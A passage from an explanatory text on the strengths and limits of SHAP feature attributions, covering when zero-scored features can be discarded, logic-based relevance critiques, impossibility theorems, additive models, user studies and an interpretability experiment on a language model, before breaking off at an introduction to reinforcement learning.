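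Whether a feature can be ignored depends on which inputs count. In the earlier example, $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$. If only the two inputs that occur count, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), either feature can be discarded, but not both, since the remaining one determines the output. If all four combinations of +1 and −1 count, only $x_2$ can be discarded.

### A zero score for a feature that matters

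A feature with a mean absolute marginal SHAP value of exactly 0 cannot always be discarded, even on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a dataset with two features whose points form a ring, and a function that varies with feature 1 on the ring even though feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 at every point.

They also give a version on a three-by-three grid with data in only four cells. The function below works the same way. The four cells marked "data" are equally likely, and the other five never occur.

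| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_1 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | −3 | 0 (data) | 3 |
| $x_2 = 2$ | 1 (data) | 0 | −1 (data) |
| $x_2 = 3$ | −3 | 0 (data) | 3 |

The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 2) differ only in $x_1$, and their outputs are 1 and −1, so $x_1$ can't be discarded. Yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ at (1, 2) is 0. The base value is 0, and each feature equals 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If $x_2$ is added first, the expected output is the weighted average of the middle row, which is 0. Adding $x_1$ then raises it to 1, so $x_1$ gets a credit of 1. If $x_1$ is added first, the expected output is the weighted average of the left column, (−3)/4 + 1/2 + (−3)/4 = −1, so $x_1$ gets a credit of −1. Its SHAP value is the average of the two credits, which is 0. For (3, 2) the signs of the credits reverse, and for the other two inputs every credit is 0.

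The −3s in the left column cause the cancellation, and they belong to inputs that never occur. As a result, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 0.5. This ranking is backwards, because $x_1$ alone determines the output on all four real inputs, so feature 2 is the one that could be ignored.

A computer can easily find examples like this because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear conditions. They required feature 1's SHAP value to be zero at every real input and maximised the difference between the function's outputs at two inputs that differ only in feature 1.

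In an ordinary trained model, exact cancellation at every data point would be a remarkable coincidence, so the ring is not evidence that it happens often. Partial cancellation is less of a coincidence, and it can lower a feature's rank without bringing its score to zero.

### Zero over every combination

The extended support is the set of all combinations of the values that each feature takes separately. In the grid, it is all nine cells. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can be discarded over the extended support if and only if its marginal SHAP value is 0 at every point there. The real data lie inside the extended support, so a feature that meets this condition can be discarded over them too.

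With two features the proof is short. Write $v_1(x_1)$ for the expected output when only $x_1$ is known, $v_2(x_2)$ for the same with $x_2$, and $v_0$ for the base value. If the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0, then

$$f(x_1, x_2) = v_2(x_2) + v_0 - v_1(x_1).$$

If this equation holds for every combination, we can average both sides over $x_2$. The left side becomes $v_1(x_1)$, and the right side becomes a constant minus $v_1(x_1)$. So $v_1(x_1)$ is constant, and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. In the grid example, the equation fails at the corners, so the averaging step is invalid.

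For more features, the proof writes the SHAP value as the average payoff of subsets that include the feature minus the average payoff of subsets that leave it out. The second average never varies with the feature, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the first can't vary with it either. The hard part is showing that the model's own output can't vary with the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do this by using Lie algebra, which deals with operations whose order matters, to prove that the averaging can be undone. The full set of features always contributes the model's own output with weight $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the averaging can't completely erase a dependence.

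Over the extended support, all the features with zero scores can also be discarded together. This is an advantage over using the data alone, where either of two duplicate features can be discarded, but not both.

### Shuffling the columns

The theorem leads to a simple procedure:

1. Put the data in a table with one row per input and one column per feature.
2. Shuffle each column independently. Every feature keeps its own values, but the links between features disappear.
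3. Run Kernel SHAP with the shuffled table as both the background data and the inputs to explain.
4. Average the absolute values for each feature.

On a large sample from the grid, shuffling raises feature 1's score from 0 to 0.5 and leaves feature 2's at 0.5. For the risk score with independent features, shuffling changes the feature scores only by chance.

Scores are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a bound for small ones. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's exact score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

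$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

where the average is over shuffled inputs. For Kernel SHAP, $\varepsilon$ grows by an allowance for sampling error. The proof doesn't need Kernel SHAP's estimates to be close to the exact SHAP values.

This bound is weak. With ten features and a score of 0.001, it allows a mean squared error of 0.1, or a typical error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. With 79 features, the bound is lower than 0.25 only if the score is below 0.00004.

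The proof contains a better bound that uses squares instead of absolute values. The mean squared error is at most $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value. If a feature's SHAP values in the ten-feature model are all about 0.001 in size, the root mean squared error is at most about 0.01. Squaring also gives more weight to rare effects, such as the effect of a past bankruptcy in the earlier example.

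### What the guarantee leaves open

A small score after shuffling can justify removing a feature, but a large score doesn't show that the feature is needed on real data. In the grid, feature 2 scores 0.5 but can be discarded over the four real inputs. Both features of the earlier model $6x_1 - 5x_2$ also have large scores, but since $x_2$ copies $x_1$, a user could reproduce every real prediction from either one alone.

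Ignoring a feature with a small but nonzero score can also cause large errors on real rows. The bound averages the error over shuffled rows, and real rows may be a tiny fraction of these. If ten yes/no features always agree, and each is yes half the time, real inputs make up 2 of 1,024 equally likely combinations, so even a large error on both would barely change the average. It is safer to check each real row directly, by averaging the model's output over the feature's possible values while holding the other features fixed, and comparing the result with the model's actual output.

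The theorem is about replacing one fixed model with a function of fewer features. It doesn't predict how a model retrained without the feature would perform, since that model might make better or worse use of the remaining features. A zero score also doesn't prove that the program never reads the feature, because the program could read the value and then multiply it by zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to make the existing practice of removing features by SHAP score sound, but they don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for this and note that better methods exist.

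If an analyst keeps only the top ten features, sampling error could determine which feature comes tenth. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) provides tests of whether the top $K$ features, or their order, are stable. It also gives two sampling algorithms that identify the top $K$ with a chosen probability. These methods address only noise in the scores, so they would still rank feature 1 last in the unshuffled grid with high confidence.

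### The objection from formal logic

Other critics argue that SHAP can be wrong about which features matter even when its values are computed exactly, the features are independent and every combination of feature values occurs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) made this argument first for single predictions by classifiers, using a definition of importance from logic.

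An abductive explanation of a prediction is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when they are fixed at their actual values, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. A prediction can have several such sets. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it is in at least one of them and irrelevant if it is in none.

Marques-Silva and Huang, in *Explainability is Not a Game*, imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes part in. The classifier uses three features, and all 12 kinds of student are equally likely:

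| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, any home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, non-urban home | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model predicts 1 for an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences. Honours status guarantees this prediction, and only a change in honours status could alter it. So honours status is relevant, while home and field of study are irrelevant.

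The base value is 17/12, or about 1.42. Honours status gets the following credits, depending on what is already known:

| Already known | Expected number | Credit to honours | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.42 → 1 | −0.42 | 1/3 |
| Urban home | 1.67 → 1 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Urban home and sciences | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The weighted average for the only relevant feature is exactly 0. The two irrelevant features, home and field of study, get 0.08 and −0.5, so SHAP divides all the credit between them.

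Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a simpler family of examples in *The Explanation Game*, with two yes/no features and a constant $\alpha$ that can be any number except zero. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is $1 - 6\alpha$ if $x_2 = 0$ and $1 + 2\alpha$ if $x_2 = 1$. For the input (1, 1), $x_2$ is irrelevant because $x_1 = 1$ already fixes the output, yet $x_1$ gets a SHAP score of 0 and $x_2$ gets $\alpha$. The irrelevant feature's score can therefore be as large as one likes, but its size is always an eighth of the range of the model's outputs.

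These models are contrived, so the critics also looked at published ones. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For classifiers built from five public datasets, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

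The count includes mild cases, because it compares the largest value among the irrelevant features with the smallest among the relevant ones. The same work describes a meningitis patient whose area of residence is relevant but has a SHAP value of 0. Four sets of features each guarantee this patient's prediction, and one of them contains only petechiae (small spots on the skin). Residence appears in only one of the four, with age, seizures and headache. It plays such a small part that a value of 0 hardly seems a serious error.

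### Scores that respect relevance

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, blame the value function and keep the Shapley value. They replace the model's expected output with a payoff that is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

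The honours student's scores become 1 for honours status and 0 for the other two features. If features are added one at a time, a feature's corrected score is the share of possible orders in which adding it completes a guarantee of the prediction. The score is therefore 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For the meningitis patient, adding residence completes a guarantee only when age, seizures and headache come before it and petechiae, vomiting and neck stiffness come after it. This happens in 1 of every 140 orders, so residence's corrected score is about 0.007, close to its original SHAP value.

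When the output is a number, the user has to decide how large a change counts. If changes of up to 7 points don't count for the risk score of 22, both features are needed to guarantee the prediction, and each gets 1/2. With a tolerance of 8 points, a missed payment is enough by itself because the score can only fall to 14, so the missed payment gets 1 and high debt gets 0. The ordinary SHAP values of 4.25 and 3.25 don't depend on this threshold.

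Guarantees also take a lot of computation to check. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. The same difficulty applies to computing any score that is zero for every irrelevant feature and no others.

The critics' software, nuSHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders in which features join. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee may fail outside the sample. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement on the top five features ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on the digits. On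 the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated. That is too strong for the iris data. The digit images are a harsh test, because two methods could favour the same region of a picture without sharing any of their top five pixels. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, since it has no independent standard of importance.

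### Two different questions

A defender of SHAP can reply to the critics that it does not measure relevance. An abductive explanation identifies what guarantees the honours student's prediction of 1, while SHAP accounts for the difference between that prediction and the average of 1.42. The average is above 1 because the classifier predicts 4 or 7 for arts students outside the honours programme. Learning that this student studies sciences rules those cases out and lowers the expected prediction. The −0.5 for field of study is therefore a reasonable measure of how that feature contributes to the difference, but a very bad guide for a student who wants to change the prediction.

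*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* rejects this reply, arguing that these values would mislead people who use them to make decisions, whatever meaning one attached to them. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the contributions will reflect any effect the features have on the classifier's output.

The honours example refutes that claim, since honours status has an effect and gets 0. It doesn't refute the dummy condition, under which a feature that never changes the output gets 0, because field of study changes the output for other students. Whether SHAP is misleading also depends partly on the definition. Létoffé and colleagues call a set of scores misleading whenever it gives zero to a relevant feature or credit to an irrelevant one, so any method with a different aim will be misleading in their sense. Still, many readers of a SHAP chart take a zero to mean that the feature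 makes no difference, which is a mistake when the chart explains a single prediction.

The two sides disagree less about global scores than it appears. A feature is irrelevant to the prediction for every possible input if and only if it never changes the output, and so can be discarded over all combinations of feature values. By the extended-support theorem, these are exactly the features whose SHAP values are 0 everywhere. The critics' examples can therefore occur at some inputs but never at all of them. Averaged over the 12 kinds of student, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1.22 for field of study, 0.47 for honours status and 0.25 for home, so these scores would not lead a reader to discard honours status.

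That protection disappears if the chart covers only some of the students. Suppose the college explains its predictions for urban students in humanities and sciences but keeps all 12 kinds of student as the background. Honours status then has a SHAP value of 0 for every student in the chart, although it alone determines whether the prediction is 1 or 0. If the college also limits the background to these students, honours status scores 0.5 and the other two features score 0.

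## Testing whether the account shows how the model works

A global SHAP chart can correctly show which features a model relies on without showing how the output changes when those features change. One way to test whether the chart shows how the model works is to look for a second model with the same chart but a different input–output rule. If such a model exists, nobody can work out the rule from the chart alone.

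### Equal charts for different rules

The model $g = 8.5 + 7a + 5b$, which came up earlier, is such a twin of the risk score:

| Applicant | Risk score | SHAP values ($a$, $b$) | $g$ | SHAP values ($a$, $b$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | −2.75, −1.75 | 8.5 | −3.5, −2.5 |
| Missed payment only | 14 | 2.75, −3.25 | 15.5 | 3.5, −2.5 |
| High debt only | 12 | −4.25, 1.75 | 13.5 | −3.5, 2.5 |
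| Both | 22 | 4.25, 3.25 | 20.5 | 3.5, 2.5 |

$g$ and the risk score have the same base value (14.5) and the same bars (3.5 for a missed payment and 2.5 for high debt), although a missed payment always adds 7 to $g$ and adds either 4 or 10 to the risk score.

The twin is the straight-line model that best fits the risk score, but the model $3.5 + 17a + 15b - 20ab$ also has the same base value and bars. It gives 3.5 to an applicant with neither feature, 20.5 for a missed payment alone, 18.5 for high debt alone and 15.5 for both. In this model, missing a payment raises the score by 17 if debt is low and lowers it by 3 if debt is high. The bars therefore don't even show whether a missed payment always raises an applicant's score.

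The three models also have identical partial dependence plots, because the average output of each is 11 without a missed payment and 18 with one. Using these plots instead of SHAP would therefore not help here, although Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, advise clinical researchers to do so when showing the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk.

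Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots do distinguish the models. Each plot has one line per applicant, showing how the model's output for that applicant would change if one feature changed. For a missed payment, the lines rise by 4 or 10 in the risk score, rise by 7 in $g$, and either rise by 17 or fall by 3 in the third model.

Some SHAP plots can also distinguish the risk score from $g$. In a beeswarm plot, the missed-payment row has dots at four positions for the risk score but only two for $g$. A dependence plot coloured by debt shows that the extra spread is related to debt, and SHAP interaction values measure the interaction separately.

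The full table of SHAP values contains even more information, because each row still gives that applicant's exact score. This information is lost only when someone averages the columns.

A reader can even use the table to work out outputs that nobody has explained. Suppose the reader has only the rows for the applicants with neither feature and with both, and knows that all four kinds of applicant are equally likely. The base value of 14.5 is the average of the four scores, so the two missing scores must add up to 26. For an applicant with neither feature, the Shapley formula makes the SHAP value of $a$ minus that of $b$ equal to half the high-debt-only score minus half the missed-payment-only score. That difference is −1, so the high-debt-only score is 12 and the missed-payment-only score is 14, and the reader has recovered the whole rule from two explanations.

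### Inferring outputs that nobody has explained

This worked because the risk score has only four possible inputs. For richer models, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can fail to improve on random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour.

Their theorems cover any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the output minus the base value, which is the efficiency condition. It is linear if its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of the individual models. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorems also assume that the model could come from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks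 easily meet.

Two small models show the idea. Each has one feature, which takes the values 1 to 5 with equal chance:

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both models have an average output of 2 and an output of 3 when the feature is 3, so by completeness the feature's SHAP value is 1 in both. Yet raising the feature from 3 to 4 raises model A's output by 1 and lowers model B's by 2. Suppose someone who sees the value 1 guesses with probability $p$ that the output will rise, and otherwise guesses that it will fall. The guess is right with probability $p$ for model A and $1-p$ for model B, so no way of reading the value can be right more than half the time for both models. Adding the same function of other features to both models doesn't change this, because by linearity this feature's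 value stays at 1.

This rules out a common inference, from a feature's SHAP value to what happens when that feature changes a little. An applicant who wants a better score, or a developer who suspects that a model responds to something irrelevant, wants to know the effect of such a change. But the SHAP value compares the output with an average over the whole background, and the model can behave in almost any way near the input without changing that comparison. The result concerns the worst case. It shows that no reading of the values is guaranteed to be correct, but it doesn't show that trained models often behave like model B.

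Running the model again is a much more direct way to find out. One run with the feature set to 4 distinguishes A from B. More generally, if at least 5% of the inputs near an applicant would get a different decision, a random sample of 59 nearby inputs has about a 95% chance of including at least one that would. An exact marginal SHAP explanation with ten features and 100 background rows takes 102,400 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined a concrete task, repeatedly evaluating the model can do better than many complex attribution methods. This is good advice for someone who already knows what to ask, but a developer with 300 features and no particular suspicion may still want SHAP values to decide where to look.

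A global account uses many explanations, which can help with this problem. For example, a dependence plot of all five feature values would distinguish A from B. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that more explanations don't always help.

An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of the model's outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. It can be proved that marginal SHAP is completely uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth when the features vary continuously. This holds for any finite number of explanations, so a million rows of SHAP values guarantee no more about the model's other outputs than one row does.

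The proof uses the fact that an input's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. With continuous features, a new input almost never shares an exact value with an explained one. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate the new inputs in tiny leaves and give them any outputs without changing the SHAP values of the explained inputs.

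The risk score avoids this problem because its features are yes/no, so most pairs of applicants share a value. Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is also informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, if data can occur in every cell. If two features are always equal, so that all data lie on the grid's diagonal, marginal SHAP becomes uninformative again, even when the reader knows that the average output is zero. Changing the outputs off the diagonal can then produce any SHAP values without affecting any real prediction.

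Limiting a tree's depth also makes SHAP informative. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 different outputs, so it can't isolate every new input. This guarantee is less useful for the large models that people usually explain. The sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree that may be 6,000 levels deep, and the proof then requires more than $2^{6000}$ inputs.

Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, which requires an explanation to rule out a model with certainty. A data scientist might reasonably dismiss a tree with thousands of tiny, very different leaves as improbable, but the paper leaves such probabilistic arguments to future research. It recommends telling users how complex the model is when giving them the explanation, because otherwise they can't tell whether their conclusions hold.

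An individual SHAP value can be misleading even when the model is smooth. Létoffé and colleagues construct regression models whose outputs can change only at a limited rate, and SHAP still produces scores for them that are misleading under the relevance definition.

### Rules that SHAP does recover

SHAP works very well for additive models, in which each feature makes its own contribution whatever the others are:

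$$f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that marginal SHAP exactly recovers each feature's contribution to a generalized additive model. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is its contribution $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of that contribution, so the dots in a dependence plot lie on the true curve, shifted up or down. This holds for a curve of any shape, even if the features are correlated. Conditional SHAP gives the same result only if the features are independent.

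Another test used the approximate SHAP values that people compute in practice. It ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings on an additive model trained on census data. The values for the plotted feature lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

If a model is known to be additive, a few SHAP explanations can be enough to predict its output for every possible input. For example, ten features with five possible values each give 9,765,625 possible inputs. Five explained inputs are enough if together they include every value of every feature. Their SHAP values give the contributions of all 50 feature values, and adding the ten that apply to an input to the base value gives the model's output for that input.

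Günther and colleagues nevertheless prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. The two results are compatible because SHAP gives the exact height of the curve only at each explained value. If the feature is continuous and the curve can jump anywhere, these heights don't determine the ones in between. A reader who draws a smooth line through the dots is assuming something about the model that the SHAP values don't establish.

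Models with interactions need a longer description, called a functional decomposition. It writes the output as the base value plus a component for each subset of features, the same contributions that Štrumbelj and Kononenko used to derive the Shapley formula. For marginal SHAP, the three models with equal bars have these components:

| Component | Risk score | $g$ | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
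| Base value | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Missed payment: yes / no | 3.5 / −3.5 | 3.5 / −3.5 | 3.5 / −3.5 |
| High debt: yes / no | 2.5 / −2.5 | 2.5 / −2.5 | 2.5 / −2.5 |
| Pair: both or neither / only one | 1.5 / −1.5 | 0 / 0 | −5 / 5 |

The models differ only in the last row. SHAP splits each component equally among its features. Writing $f_S$ for the component of a group $S$, Bordt and von Luxburg give the SHAP value with $d$ features as

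$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \frac{1}{d} f_{1\dots d},$$

where the sums run over the other features. After the split, a reader of one explanation can't tell a simple effect from a complicated interaction.

The decomposition explains why the partial dependence plots were equal too. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* points out that a partial dependence plot for one feature contains only that feature's own component, while a SHAP value also includes interactions of every order. The paper therefore recommends estimating the whole decomposition, which also yields SHAP values with little extra computation. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) adds that the same decomposition underlies partial dependence plots, permutation importance and marginal SHAP. Agreement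 among these methods is thus weaker confirmation than agreement among unrelated tests.

A full decomposition determines the input–output rule, because adding up the components gives the output for any input. But with ten features the decomposition already has 1,024 components, and high-order ones are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a function shaped like a multi-dimensional checkerboard, which consists of a single interaction. With enough samples, they could estimate an interaction of three features precisely. They could reliably detect an interaction of seven features, but estimating it precisely would have taken too many samples to be practical. With few samples, the estimates also contained lower-order effects that the function did not have.

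A model can be easy to explain even when its decomposition is long. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, finds the training examples most similar to an input and predicts their most common label. Bordt and von Luxburg found that such classifiers had very high degrees of interaction, yet one can explain a prediction by describing the procedure and showing the neighbours. SHAP suits rules that are short when written as a sum of feature effects, but it can make other simple rules look complicated.

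### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to this preference for sums. They consider a product of independent features that each average zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is zero, so all the credit goes to whichever feature is added last. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. For $f = x_1x_2$ with $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

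Equal credit is a fair measure of how much the output relies on each feature, because replacing either one with its average reduces the output from 1 to 0. But it doesn't show the model's rule, under which raising $x_1$ by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, whereas raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 10. SHAP interaction values would help because they would assign all the credit to the pair and none to either feature alone.

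Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional SHAP depends on whether a duplicate feature counts as a player. Suppose a lender lists high debt twice under different names, and an applicant has a risk score of 22. With one debt feature, the values are 4.25 for the missed payment and 3.25 for high debt. With two, their formulas give 4.5 for the missed payment and 1.5 for each copy of high debt. The missed payment's value changes even though the applicant and the score are the same, and a reader who looks at only one copy would think that debt matters much less. Causal knowledge can settle which copy should count, and treating the copies as one player restores the original values. Both remedies require someone to notice the duplication, which is much harder when the two features are only nearly identical.

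Another objection is that SHAP may not make the comparison people want. Kumar and colleagues cite research that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares the output with an average that may not match anyone's actual output, just as no applicant has a risk score of 14.5. Kumar and colleagues accept that a different background can give a clearer contrast, but they object that each SHAP value still averages over many partial changes, most of which nobody asked about.

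People are selective about which causes they name. In one example, a species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people prefer to name the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Compared with a baseline that has none of the three causes, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This order matches people's preference, but the values don't show that the beetle would not have grown long wings outside those temperatures, or that it would still have grown them with only one of the mutations.

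Their example about acting on SHAP values has a single feature. Let $f = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, the highest possible. The average output is 0, so the SHAP value is 2. This person might see a large positive value for a feature that is already above average and try to raise it further, but any change would lower the output.

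The example shows that a single SHAP value is unreliable as advice. It is a much weaker objection to a global account, because a dependence plot of many people would show the curve peaking at 1. But if several features interact, the plot would show a scatter of dots, and the person would do better to run the model on the change they are considering.

### What people conclude from the charts

Even if a chart contains the rule, its readers may not find it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. They studied two tools, the SHAP package and software for training additive models that people can read directly. According to Kumar and colleagues' summary, many participants did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet they used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Because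 the study also covered directly readable models, its finding that people trusted the tools too much applies to more than Shapley values.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied global charts in *Summarize with Caution*. They first interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value in their work. Several knew that such rankings can hide rare but large effects.

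Seven of the ten then took part in a longer study. Each saw a notebook with the usual bar chart, a beeswarm plot and a dependence plot for every feature, and described what the model had learned. They then saw a second notebook, which also ranked the features in three other ways: by the range of their SHAP values, by that range without the top and bottom 5%, and by how often a feature's SHAP value was among the three largest for a person. Four participants studied a model of income and three a model of mortality.

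The feature rankings differed considerably depending on how the SHAP values were summarized. In the income model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute value than weekly working hours (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

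Five of the seven participants said they would look into such disagreements to learn about the model or find faults. One noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that suggested missing or mistyped data. Participants also became less sure that they understood the model. The beeswarm plots in the first notebook already showed the full distributions, but they had not prevented overconfidence. So a busy reader may not notice the difference between the risk score and its twin, even when a beeswarm plot shows it.

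The study is small, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the change may come from spending longer with the model. Losing confidence in a wrong answer is useful, but the study didn't measure whether the participants' new descriptions were more accurate.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in a much larger experiment. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants decided whether each case was a risk and reported how confident they were. They saw cases with either one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation. The conditions came in random order, and participants didn't know which version they were seeing.

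No version made the participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard technical measures of explanation quality also poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations. The experiment doesn't directly test global charts, because participants saw explanations of single cases and judged those cases rather than describing the model. It is still strong evidence that feeling better informed is a bad measure of whether an explanation has worked.

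*Explanation Navigator* (2026) offers a reason for such misplaced confidence. Its participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed directly, such as the ranking of features for one prediction. When they needed something it did not show, they filled the gap with plausible assumptions. This happened with ICE plots too, where all the participants tried to work out which features mattered most from the slopes or shapes of the curves, which don't show that. So ICE plots can reveal the difference between the three models with equal bars, but they can lead to other mistakes.

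Experience may change how people use these tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove novices, while efficiency and caution mattered more to experts. Caution should reduce overconfidence, but pressure to be efficient increases it. Okeson's participants, for example, worried that they would not have time to compare several charts.

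The most direct test of whether people have learned a model's rule is to ask them to predict its outputs. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that did this with a simple model whose workings some participants could see. Those participants predicted its outputs better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Knowing a model's rule is therefore a separate skill from judging whether its output is right, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

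### Different programs for the same function

Someone who could predict every output of a model might still not know how the model computes them. For example, the arithmetic program, the stored table and the small neural network from the first section all produce the same risk scores in different ways.

SHAP can't distinguish between programs that produce the same outputs in different ways, because its payoffs are averages of those outputs. This is true of both marginal and conditional SHAP, and of everything calculated from the payoffs, including global scores, dependence plots, interaction values and the full functional decomposition. More data or a better estimator would not change this.

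Some researchers regard implementation invariance as a virtue. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes it as a condition under which two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same attributions. This makes sense for assigning credit to inputs. If a bank rewrites its software in another programming language without changing any score, an applicant's explanation shouldn't change.

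An engineer who has to modify the program needs to know whether it calculates scores with the formula $10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab$ or looks them up in a stored table. SHAP values don't show this, because they are the same for both programs. Changing the 4 to a 5 in the formula raises the scores of all applicants with a missed payment, while changing one entry in the table affects only one kind of applicant.

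Learning about the internal computation requires looking at the parts inside the program and preferably changing them. In the small network, switching off the hidden unit that detects applicants with both features should lower their score from 22 to 16 and leave everyone else's score unchanged. That result would be good evidence that this unit produces the interaction. The program with the stored table has no such unit to switch off.

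Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this kind of experiment on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital. An attribution to the words of the prompt could credit "Dallas" and "capital" in either case.

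The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network and used it to find patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. In the original model, they then suppressed these patterns and added patterns that represented California. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced California's capital.

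The experiment doesn't fully explain even this one answer, because the researchers found signs of a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each result concerned particular prompts, not the model's behaviour as a whole.

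## Applying SHAP to reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, acts repeatedly, and each action affects which situation comes next. Someone using SHAP to explain an agent therefore has more outputs to choose from than with a credit model, which only scores each applicant, and the data come from the agent's own behaviour.

### States, policies and return

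Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a list of features such as a vehicle's position and speed, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designer sets higher for better results. One run is called an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and observations is called a trajectory.

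The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It often gives a probability for each action rather than a single choice. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards:

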